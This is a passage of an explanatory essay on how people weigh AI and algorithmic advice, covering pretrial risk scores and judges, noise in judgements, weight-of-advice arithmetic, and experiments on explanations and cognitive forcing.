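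The judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggest they had aims besides preventing crime. In particular, they were lenient towards young defendants, who tend to receive high risk scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) notes that young defendants' sentences would have become longer if judges had followed the tool. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same crime, and the 20-year-old has the higher score. A judge who gives him the shorter sentence has made a mistake if her only aim is to prevent crime, but not if she believes that young people are less to blame for what they do.

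Virginia's judges also differed in what they knew and thought about risk assessment, and *Ghosting the Machine* reports that they varied widely in whether and how they followed it. In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that judges' use of the scores declined over time. A judge might have lost interest in the scores or concluded that they added little to what she already knew.

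These results make it hard to say how good a risk tool is without knowing who uses it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) attributes the disappointing results of such tools in court at least largely to differences in how closely judges follow them.

### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

Judges respond differently to the same risk score partly because of their own skill, leniency and beliefs, and partly because of features of the job, such as who takes the blame for a mistake. Kentucky provides evidence about blame because its judges could already use risk scores before the state added recommendations.

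*Roadblock to Reform*, a 2018 report by the American Constitution Society, found that Kentucky's release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. The report describes "tremendous variation among judges" in how closely they followed the tools in Kentucky and Virginia.

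The recommendations did change decisions, though. Albright analysed about 131,000 Kentucky cases and compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who received the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without requiring money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. This is compatible with the much smaller rise in the release rate, because many defendants can pay bail and leave jail anyway.

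Some of the 15-point rise could have come from the scores themselves, since the 2011 law also made judges consider them. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, she finds that the recommendation raised the share of lenient bail decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Only 16% of defendants just above that line received lenient bail, so the relative increase was 30–40%.

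Some defendants were accused of minor crimes and had no risk points. Judges could already see that these people were low risk, so the recommendation gave judges almost no new information. But after the state introduced it, judges became about 15 percentage points more likely to release these defendants without requiring money, from a starting rate of 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge released someone who then committed a crime, she could say she had followed the state's recommendation. She could therefore accept more risk without changing her estimate of it, like an executive who can blame the AI for a loss. But Albright did not measure fear of blame directly. Judges might also have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for overriding the recommendation.

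### Race and the same score

Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same level of risk, according to a 2019 version of Albright's research reported by The Intercept (2020). As a result, according to *Ghosting the Machine*, the tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release, although the state had introduced it as a reform. The main text of Albright's 2025 paper covers the overall effect of recommendations and does not report this comparison.

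A gap like this can arise even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one judge hears 90 white and 10 Black defendants who were recommended for leniency, and follows the recommendation for 80% of each group. A judge in another court hears 50 of each and follows it for 40% of each group. Across both courts, white defendants receive the recommended leniency 66% of the time and Black defendants only 47%. Comparing defendants who appeared before the same judge would show how much of a gap comes from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. Training judges to treat their own defendants equally would reduce that part of the gap, but not the part that comes from differences between courts.

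In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm did. Judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to have smaller gaps, so there is no sign that weaker judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

### Elections, time and supervisors

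An institutional cause is easiest to see when the same judges change their behaviour while the tool stays the same. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election in competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards. Their skill and personality are unlikely to have changed and changed back in that time. The extra scrutiny around the election did not seem to help them use the algorithm better, as misconduct rates barely changed.

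Fear of blame could explain both the election and the Kentucky findings. A judge who releases a defendant can expect less blame if the recommendation was to release, and more if it was to detain. Albright gives the example of Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for his removal after his office set low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime. Some critics said the bail decision did not fit the man's risk assessment.

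A judge may also use scores differently from one case to the next. TechYes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024) describes a study by Esthappan in which some judges said they used scores to save time because hearings often last less than five minutes. Judges often deferred to the scores when they thought a charge had more to do with poverty or addiction than with public safety, and in these cases they saw little risk to their reputation if they were wrong. These are the judges' own accounts, and they may not know or admit everything that influences them.

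Supervisors can narrow the differences between the people below them. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, by David Hausman, is about US immigration officers, whose risk tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. The tool then recommended detention far more often, but officers overrode that recommendation only slightly more often than before. Supervisors offset that small increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release people. Albright, citing Hausman's research, reports that release rates fell by 50%, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the end of release recommendations may not explain the whole fall. Someone who looked only at final decisions might think that all the officers trusted the tool, when some had disagreed with it and been overruled.

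### Trials that withhold the score

*Man and machine* (2026) cites a study in which judges who received the PSA followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but they might have made many of the same decisions without it.

A randomised trial can show whether a risk score changes a judge's decision or only matches the one the judge would have made anyway. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues describe what they believe is the first such trial in real criminal cases, in Wisconsin. They gave a judge the PSA's scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases and withheld them in the others. Any systematic difference between the two sets of decisions must come from the PSA. The selective labels problem remains, because randomly providing scores does not reveal what detained defendants would have done if released.

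*Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a related trial in Utah and develops a method for comparing judges alone, judges with the PSA, and the PSA alone. In that study, a defendant counts as "released" if the judge did not require cash bail, so some "released" defendants may have stayed in jail for other reasons.

Child protection allows a more direct test than bail. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial, with a sample of 4,681, that randomly gave some workers access to an algorithm when they were deciding which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 29% lower when workers had the algorithm than when they decided on their own. The researchers could count these injuries among all the children because a child can be hospitalized whether or not anyone has investigated the family. Bail researchers have no equivalent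 outcome for defendants in jail.

The algorithm also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. According to Grimon and Mills, the workers became better at scrutinising other information that the algorithm had drawn attention to, rather than simply copying its scores. This may help explain why the tool succeeded where many court tools have not, although the two settings differ in too many ways to be sure. The 29% is an average, so individual workers may have gained much more or much less.

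Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied another child-protection service, a hotline where a technical fault caused the tool to display some incorrect risk scores. After the service introduced the tool, workers' decisions moved closer to its assessments overall, but workers were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong. They must have been drawing on other information, such as the details of the call. A score distorted by a fault may conflict with the facts of a case in a way that a worker can notice, so the result does not show that workers could improve on a correctly calculated score, which is what the bail judges were trying to do.

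## Does shared AI advice make decisions more alike, and should it?

Giving every judge in a court the same risk score may make their decisions less alike, because some judges follow the score and others don't. Whether that is a problem depends on why the judges differ. In some jobs, two people can both be right to make different decisions from the same advice.

### How advice changes the spread

Suppose several managers each estimate next month's sales. Their first estimates have a mean of μ and a variance of σ². (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, σ, is the standard deviation.) Every manager then sees the same AI forecast, a, and moves a share w of the way towards it, where w is the weight of advice from the first section. A manager who started at x ends at

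final estimate = x + w(a − x)

The weight can differ between managers. If it is statistically independent of x, so that managers who started high are no more likely to follow the AI than those who started low, then

variance afterwards = E[(1 − w)²] × σ² + Var(w) × (a − μ)²

Here E means the average over the managers, and Var(w) is the variance of their weights.

This follows from measuring each estimate by its distance from the advice. A manager who starts x − a away ends (1 − w)(x − a) away. The average of these final distances is (1 − E[w])(μ − a), and the average of their squares is E[(1 − w)²] × [σ² + (μ − a)²]. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which is E[(1 − w)²] × σ² + (μ − a)² × [E[(1 − w)²] − (1 − E[w])²]. The difference in the last brackets is Var(w).

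The σ² term is what remains of the managers' original disagreement. The Var(w) term is new disagreement, which arises because they give the AI different weights. This second term grows with the square of the distance between the AI's forecast and the managers' average, so it is negligible when the two are close but can make up most of the total when they are far apart.

If the first estimates have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation afterwards is as follows.

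| How the managers respond | AI forecasts 50 | AI forecasts 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves halfway | 5 | 5 |
| Half copy the AI, half ignore it | 7 | 21 |
| A third copy it, a third ignore it, a third move halfway | 6 | 18 |

The average weight is 0.5 in every row. When half of the managers copy a forecast of 90 and half ignore it, the variance is 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 1,600 = 450, so the standard deviation is about 21. That is about twice their original disagreement, although nobody has moved away from the AI's forecast. In this group, any AI forecast more than about 14 units from the managers' original average would increase their disagreement.

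The independence assumption may not hold in practice. Fu and Hanaki found that students' responses to ChatGPT's advice depended on how far it was from their own estimates. If half of the managers start at 40, half start at 60, and the AI forecasts 90, the standard deviation depends on which managers copy the AI. It is 21, as the formula predicts, if half of each group copy it. It is 25 if all the managers who started at 60 copy it and the others don't, perhaps because 90 seems less absurd to those who started closer to it. In the opposite case, where only the managers who started at 40 copy it, the standard deviation is 15.

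Advice can also divide people who agreed on a yes-or-no decision. All four investors in the first section would have declined without the AI, and its recommendation changed only Ana's mind.

### Averaging and choosing

The spread of decisions therefore depends on whether people average the advice with their own view or choose between the two. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people mainly use these two strategies when they revise a numerical estimate after seeing someone else's. In their experiments, people chose one estimate outright close to half the time and averaged the two about a fifth of the time.

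As a result, weights of advice tend to peak at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between, according to Himmelstein (2022). The average is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3. An average of 0.25 could mean that everyone moves a quarter of the way toward the advice, which would reduce the standard deviation in the example from 10 to 7.5 whatever the advice is. It could also mean that a quarter of people copy the advice and the rest ignore it, in which case advice of 90 would raise the standard deviation to about 19.

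Soll and Larrick were surprised to find that averaging was the more effective strategy. It works because independent errors partly cancel out. If a manager's forecasts are typically off by 10 units and the AI's by 6, and neither is biased, copying the AI, the more accurate forecaster, leaves a typical error of 6, while a simple average leaves 5.8. Copying the AI is better only if its error variance is less than a third of the manager's, which in this example means a typical error below 5.8. The advantage of averaging shrinks if the manager and the AI have studied the same evidence, because they then tend to make the same errors.

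*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Soll, 2013) describes people as often sceptical of averaging and inclined to adopt the opinion of one perceived expert. This could make shared AI advice especially divisive, because managers would copy the AI if they considered it the expert and ignore it if they considered themselves the expert. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports that participants in an experiment often ignored advice when revising their own estimates, but averaged when combining the estimates of others. They had received the same feedback about past accuracy in both situations, so they were evidently able to average but less willing to when one of the estimates was their own.

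AI advice can carry more weight than the usual 0.2 to 0.3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates weights of 0.65 for an enterprise AI and 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert, although the margins of error are wide enough that the three may not differ. When participants saw recommendations from both AIs, they gave their own first forecast a weight of only 0.35. If everyone used that weight and saw the same two recommendations, the standard deviation of their final forecasts would be 35% of that of their first forecasts. These estimates are pooled, so they do not show how much the weights vary between people.

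*Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* (Introzzi, 2025) provides some evidence that people differ in how much they rely on AI advice, based on clusters found among people who estimated London house prices with advice from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Introzzi measured reliance by how close a person's estimate was to the AI's, so a close estimate may reflect agreement rather than reliance.

### Did advice bring house-price estimates together?

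In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) measured the spread directly, which few researchers have done. In their study, 643 American online participants estimated the prices of the same 30 apartments in New York. Everyone first practised on 10 other apartments and learned their actual prices. After making all 30 estimates, each participant reviewed them in one of five ways, three of which appear below.

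| What people saw during the review | Estimates changed | Fall in average error | Fall in average distance from the group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 29% | $8,000 (not significant) | $2,000 (not significant) |
| A statistical model's price predictions | 67% | $105,000 | $122,000 |
| Pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from most people | 39% | $33,000 | $26,000 |

The price predictions made people's estimates both more accurate and more alike. Participants had tended to set their prices too low, so accurate advice would often have been well above the group's average. They also left a third of their estimates unchanged. The formula allows the spread of estimates to grow under those conditions, but on average it shrank. It could still have grown for some of the 30 apartments.

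Professionals might not converge as readily. The participants were not estate agents, and they had just seen how inaccurate their own estimates were on the practice apartments. An experienced agent would have more reason to keep her own estimate, and a firm with both experienced and new agents could have some who ignored the model and others who copied it.

For participants who reviewed pairs of apartments, an algorithm picked out pairs they had probably ranked differently from most people. The researchers asked them to look at these pairs again but gave them no price predictions. The algorithm had learned from other people's comparisons, not from actual prices, so it could only steer participants towards the majority view. Their accuracy improved because the majority was usually right about which apartment cost more. If most people had shared a false belief, such as that distance from a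 school hardly affects prices, the same method could have made participants' answers more alike without making them more accurate.

### The case against noise

In 2021, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein published a book arguing that organisations greatly underestimate how much their employees' judgements differ. They call these differences noise. Econlib quotes the book's definition of system noise as "unwanted variability in judgments that should ideally be identical".

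Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, a summary of the book, distinguish noise from bias, which is an error that people share. If ten analysts forecast sales and their average is too high, they have an optimistic bias. If their forecasts also differ from one another, that is noise. The two add up in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + variance

In the sales example, the managers' first estimates averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the AI forecast 90. The table below shows their average squared error for two possible sales figures.

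| Response to the AI | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Error if sales are 60 | Error if sales are 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ignores it | 50 | 10 | 200 | 1,700 |
| Everyone moves halfway | 70 | 5 | 125 | 425 |
| Half copy it, half ignore it | 70 | 21 | 550 | 850 |
| Everyone copies it | 90 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The average estimate is the same whether the managers all move halfway or split into two camps, but the split is much worse if each manager acts on their own figure. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. When everyone copies the AI, there is no noise, and the managers are either exactly right or further off than if they had ignored it.

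Noise can make decisions unfair as well as inaccurate. Sibony and Sunstein cite a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years, but two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. A defendant's sentence depended heavily on which judge heard the case, as did the outcomes for the bail defendants in the previous section. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm that gave its analysts the same financial data about one company. Two analysts' valuations differed by 44% on average, much more than the firm's leaders expected.

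Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three kinds:

- Level noise is a difference in people's average judgements, as when one judge is harsher than another overall.
- Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. Two judges might be equally harsh on average, but one may be harder on repeat offenders and the other on people who harm vulnerable victims.
- Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgements of the same case, for instance because of mood or tiredness.

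Different responses to AI advice can produce pattern noise that is easy to miss. If the AI's forecasts are sometimes above and sometimes below what managers would expect, a manager who always copies them and one who always ignores them may have the same average. A company that compared only their averages would think the two were interchangeable, although they might disagree sharply whenever the AI's forecast was surprising. A manager who copies the AI only when she is tired creates occasion noise, which is variation within one person's decisions.

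Kahneman and his co-authors see algorithms as one remedy for noise, because an algorithm that receives the same inputs should produce the same output. They also warn that the algorithm may be biased. In a human-in-the-loop system, people can bring the noise back by giving the algorithm's output different amounts of weight. A chatbot may also add noise, since it can give two employees different answers to the same question.

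The argument against noise applies only to unwanted differences. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that variability is sometimes harmless or even desirable, but that when two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* gives the example of two insurance underwriters who have the same information and should set similar premiums. People who receive the same AI recommendation often have different information, and they may face different costs or hold different values.

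### When people know different things

Someone who knows something the AI does not may be right to reject its advice, and the clinical histories in the radiology experiment show that such knowledge can be valuable. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how well people use such knowledge. In their experiment, 752 online participants acted as hiring managers and predicted which of 40 job candidates a company should hire. They studied 10 past decisions, made their own prediction for each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final prediction. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct prediction, both before and after the advice.

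For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI saw ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which the researchers told them the AI did not have. The researchers' formula for the correct answers gave personality fit the most weight (1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education), so participants had good reason to overrule the AI when that rating conflicted with its recommendation.

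A third of the participants saw only the AI's recommendation, a third also saw a short version of its reasoning, and the rest saw a longer version. When the private rating was available, participants agreed with the AI on 77.3% of their final predictions if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw the short version and 81.7% if they saw the longer one. The private rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 with the longer one.

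Chen and colleagues conclude that the visible reasoning crowded out participants' own knowledge. The higher agreement supports this, because participants knew that the AI was missing an important fact. The smaller gains in accuracy are weaker evidence, because seeing the reasoning had already made participants slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was a good idea, and this left them less room to improve. Even participants who saw the longer reasoning used most of the private rating's value.

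Everyone in this experiment received the same extra fact, but in a company, one manager may have met the candidate, another may know her former employer, and a third may know that the job is about to change. If all three give the AI too much weight, their decisions will become more alike. To an outsider this would look like a reduction in noise, but the company would have lost the information each manager had.

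If the managers disagree, each may be right given what they know, like Chloe in the first section. The company would still do better if they talked to each other.

Private information also limits what an organisation can learn from a noise audit, the kind of test the investment firm gave its analysts. The firm gave everyone the same file to remove any private information. The audit measured how much the analysts differed when they had the same facts, but not how much of their disagreement in daily work came from knowing different things.

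### When mistakes have different costs

Two people can share all their information, accept the AI's estimate and still choose differently, as Ana and Dev did. Suppose an AI gives two patients the same 30% chance of having a disease that is treated with an unpleasant operation. One patient considers a needless operation as bad as leaving the disease untreated, so her decision threshold is odds of 1, or a 50% chance, and she should decline the operation. The other considers a needless operation only a quarter as bad as leaving the disease untreated, so his threshold is odds of 0.25, or a 20% chance, and he should have it.

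Whether people should use different thresholds depends on who bears the consequences. Two business owners may need different thresholds because one has savings and the other would go bankrupt after a bad investment. Two loan officers at the same bank lend the same bank's money, so the bank has little reason to want one to accept a 10% risk of default and the other only 5%. Similarly, a doctor's advice should depend on the patient's fear of the operation rather than the doctor's fear of a complaint.

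To find out why employees disagree about a case, a manager could ask them for probabilities as well as decisions, as Agarwal and colleagues asked the radiologists. If their probabilities still differ after they have shared what they know, they are weighing the evidence differently, and a record of past cases may show who weighs it better. If only their decisions differ, the manager should look at their thresholds.

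### When there is no single right answer

Some decisions have no correct answer, even in hindsight. Whether someone should accept a promotion or spend more time with their children depends on what they value. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied AI advice on dilemmas like this one. They started with 200 everyday dilemmas and kept the 18 that two language models both classified as open to reasonable disagreement and for which both models identified the same two conflicting values. They used eight of these.

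The 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. For each dilemma, the researchers used the answers to identify which of the two values a participant held more strongly and which option that value favoured. Participants then read advice from three chatbots. Someone who put caring for others above achievement, and was deciding whether to attend a friend's party or prepare for work, would read the following advice.

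| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the decision and the reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Shares only the decision | Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Shares only the reasons | Stay at home | A lasting friendship doesn't require overextending yourself | 40% |

The last column shows how often participants picked each adviser as the one they would want to ask about a similar decision. Park and colleagues conclude that people may welcome an alternative to the option they favour if it appeals to their values.

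That is possible, but the study's design could also explain the result. Two of the three advisers recommended the same option, so people who liked that option had to divide their choices between them. Together, those two received 60% of the choices. The researchers also inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire rather than asking participants what they would do. Someone who valued caring for others might still have wanted to stay at home, so the adviser who "disagreed" with her would have recommended what she already wanted to do. A fourth adviser, with the opposite recommendation and the opposite reasons, would have helped to show whether people wanted a challenge based on their own values or just a different answer.

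The preference also did not carry over when participants considered new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job applicants, where no chatbot was clearly the favourite. They declined to use any of the three in 12% of cases when the chatbot would only give advice, and in 38% when it would act for them. People who held one value much more strongly than its rival were more likely to refuse advice or a draft message. Some people who reject an AI's advice on personal matters may therefore have firm priorities rather than doubts about the AI's abilities.

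For questions like these, people can share a value and decide differently, or hold opposite values and make the same decision. If two friends receive the same advice about a promotion and choose differently, the difference isn't noise, because nobody needs their choices to match. But when a company uses AI to decide which employees to promote, employees can reasonably expect it to settle whether loyalty matters more than sales and apply the answer to everyone, even if its managers disagree.

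### When everyone makes the same mistake

If people rely heavily on one AI, they may all be wrong at once, even when the AI makes each of them more accurate. Suppose 25 analysts make independent forecasts that are each typically off by 10 units, with no shared bias. Their errors mostly cancel out, so the average of the 25 forecasts is typically off by only 2. Then each analyst moves halfway towards the same AI forecast, which is also typically off by 10. If the AI's error is independent of theirs, each analyst's typical error falls to about 7, but the typical error of their average rises to about 5.

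| | One analyst's typical error | Typical error of the 25 analysts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 10 | 2 |
| After moving halfway to the AI | 7 | 5 |

Each analyst improves because half of her own error disappears and the AI's errors are independent of hers. Their average gets worse because every forecast now contains half of the AI's error, which averaging cannot cancel out. The change therefore helps a company that relies on one analyst for each forecast but hurts one that averages all 25. The second company could avoid the loss by collecting its analysts' forecasts before they see the AI's. In McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony similarly offers the general advice to keep people's judgements independent until it is time to combine them.

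Shared mistakes can also fall repeatedly on the same people. If five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, independently of one another, about one good applicant in 3,000 will be rejected by all five. If all five follow the same AI, which wrongly rejects only 10%, one in ten will be rejected by all five. Each employer now makes half as many of these errors, but none would notice from its own records that the other four are rejecting the same good applicants.

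### Loss of variety

In matters of taste, shared AI advice may not spread a mistake, but it could still reduce variety. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) took pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 American users already followed and had GPT-4o pick one page from each pair for the user. A generic version received no information about the user, while a personalised version received the user's age, gender, some other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The researchers compared the AI's picks with a random choice from the same pairs.

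Both versions favoured popular pages, which made users' choices less distinctive. The effect was small for the generic version (0.21 standard deviations) and smaller for the personalised one (0.08). But the personalised version narrowed the range of topics more (0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the generic version). It seems to have kept choosing what was most typical of each user, so someone who mostly followed musicians but also liked cooking and football would end up with more musicians.

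In a second study, 348 participants chose films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. The generic AI's picks were again much less distinctive than people's own. Unlike in the Facebook study, the personalised AI's picks were more distinctive than people's own, so personalisation does not always make people's choices more alike. The personalised AI's picks still covered a narrower range than the generic AI's.

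These results concern an AI that decides alone, which is the same as giving its advice a weight of 1. The second study also included a milder influence, in which some participants saw a catalogue that ChatGPT had sorted to put its recommendations first, while others saw it in random order. Sorting did not significantly change how varied people's choices were, and personalised sorting made only a small difference to how distinctive they were. People who make the final choice themselves may therefore keep most of the variety in their choices, although a sorted catalogue of 150 films puts much less pressure on them than a single confident recommendation would.

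## Can AI advice be presented or adapted to suit the person using it?

When an AI sorts a catalogue, people can still pass over the items it ranks highest. Designers can intervene more forcefully by withholding a recommendation until someone has thought about the problem, by giving reasons for it, or by showing different people different things. Any of these can change how much people rely on an AI, even if its recommendation stays the same.

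### Making people think first

Doctors sometimes use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt quick, intuitive judgement and prompt people to analyse the problem. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely examine each explanation an AI gives, and instead form a general opinion of the AI and use it to decide whether to follow the advice.

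In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its recommendation and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them choose before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

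| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that accuracy on the meals it got right fell from about 72% to 67%, because people rejected some good advice along with the bad.

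Whether forcing helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. If it always improved decisions by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and worsened them by 5 when it was right, it would help overall only if the AI was right less than about 80% of the time. These are rough figures from one experiment, but a hospital with a very accurate AI could plausibly get worse decisions by making its doctors more sceptical.

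The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a first guess to a simple delay.

Buçinca and her co-authors also split participants at the median score for need for cognition. Without forcing, the upper half followed wrong advice 77% of the time, compared with 57% with forcing. In the lower half, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The lower half followed wrong advice less often partly because they made more mistakes of their own. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helped people who already liked to think.

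The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right ingredients from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half, and both gains were significant. The two halves differed more on a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement. The upper half improved from 2% to 11% on this measure, and the lower half from 3% to 6%.

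When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports a similar problem in later research, where measures that reduce over-reliance often take more time or make the system less pleasant to use. It also cites gentler alternatives. Showing the AI's two most likely answers can reduce over-reliance in some situations, as can a second opinion from another AI or other people. In fact-checking, a language model can present evidence for and against a claim.

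Another drawback of asking people to request advice is that they often work without it, especially if they have a low need for cognition. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) found that people with a high need for cognition clicked to see the advice 52% of the time, compared with 21% for those with a low need.

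### When an explanation makes bad advice more convincing

A field experiment suggests that explanations do not help people reject bad AI advice, even though poor reasoning should expose a poor recommendation. In the experiment, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 early-stage innovations should advance in a competition.

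The innovations were entries to a 2024 challenge on health equity run by MIT Solve, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 non-experts. One group worked alone, a second saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third also saw its written reasons.

Evaluators who saw the AI's reasons relied on it more. Computerworld's *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, a news report from August 2026, adds that they were more inclined to follow a wrong recommendation when it came with an explanation, and that people judged better without explanations. Both groups with AI still did better than the group without it, so the explanations only reduced the benefit of the AI's help.

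The researchers judged whether a decision was "wrong" by comparing it with those of four human experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the company Okoone. Experts can also misjudge new ideas, and nobody yet knows which of the 48 will succeed.

The researchers also changed their emphasis between versions of the paper. The abstract of an earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), linked deeper engagement with the AI's more subjective rejections to greater agreement with it, particularly when it gave no reasons. This is compatible with the later result, because explanations could raise agreement on average while close attention mattered most to people who had no explanation to read. But it suggests that the effect of explanations is less simple than the news report implies.

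*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a weaker effect from another large experiment. Explanations written by a language model made people rely somewhat more on the AI's predictions, but did not substantially change the accuracy of people's decisions, however persuasive the writing was. There were early signs that very persuasive explanations might do harm.

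Such explanations helped a great deal on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which compared four ways of presenting an AI's answers.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
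| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers would therefore have scored higher by copying all of them. People who read the language model's explanations scored higher than the AI itself. The explanations must have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, because trusting the AI more could not have raised their scores above 60%. The reported statistics suggest that fewer than 100 people took part, so the exact percentages may not hold in a larger study.

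One likely reason for the difference is that people can check an LSAT explanation against the passage, and a faulty argument conflicts with it. An evaluator who reads that a health project "lacks a clear path to scale" has little to check that claim against, and the same sentence would fit almost any early-stage idea. In the log-odds model from the first section, such an explanation may raise b, the weight a person gives the AI, without helping them see when the AI deserves that weight.

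### Learning when to show advice

If forcing works better for some people than for others, and explanations work better for some questions, a system could choose which kind of help to give each time. Buçinca, Swaroop and their co-authors built such a system. Harvard's engineering school announced the work's publication in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* in August 2026.

Participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. For someone who wanted to become more flexible, for instance, pilates was a better choice than skipping rope. On just over a quarter of the questions in the final experiments, the AI recommended the worse set and explained its choice with a true but irrelevant fact.

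Before each question, the system recorded five things:

- whether the participant had a low or high need for cognition, based on four questions
- which of four considerations decided the answer (exercise intensity, the person's goal, safety or a medical condition)
- whether the AI's recommendation was right
- how often the participant had been right about that consideration so far, classed as low or high
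- how well the participant had done on three opening questions without help, classed in the same way

The second item has four possible values and the others have two each, which makes 64 situations. In each, the system could show nothing, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

To compare these options, the system needs a definition of success. The researchers used

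reward = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d

where p is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise, and d is the same for a later question on the same consideration, which the participant answers without AI. Setting λ to 0 rewards only accuracy now, setting it to 1 rewards only learning, and a value in between rewards some of each.

The researchers first collected data from 142 people, who each answered 24 questions with a largely random choice of help. The system then used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate, Q, of the value of each option in each situation and adjusts it after every observation:

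new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

Here α controls the size of the adjustment, and γ is the weight given to later rewards. The version optimized only for accuracy used a γ of 0, so each Q approached the average accuracy of people who had received that help in that situation. If Q is 0.50 and α is 0.1, a right answer raises Q to 0.55 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.45. The version optimized for learning used a γ of 0.99, because help with one question might benefit the person several questions later.

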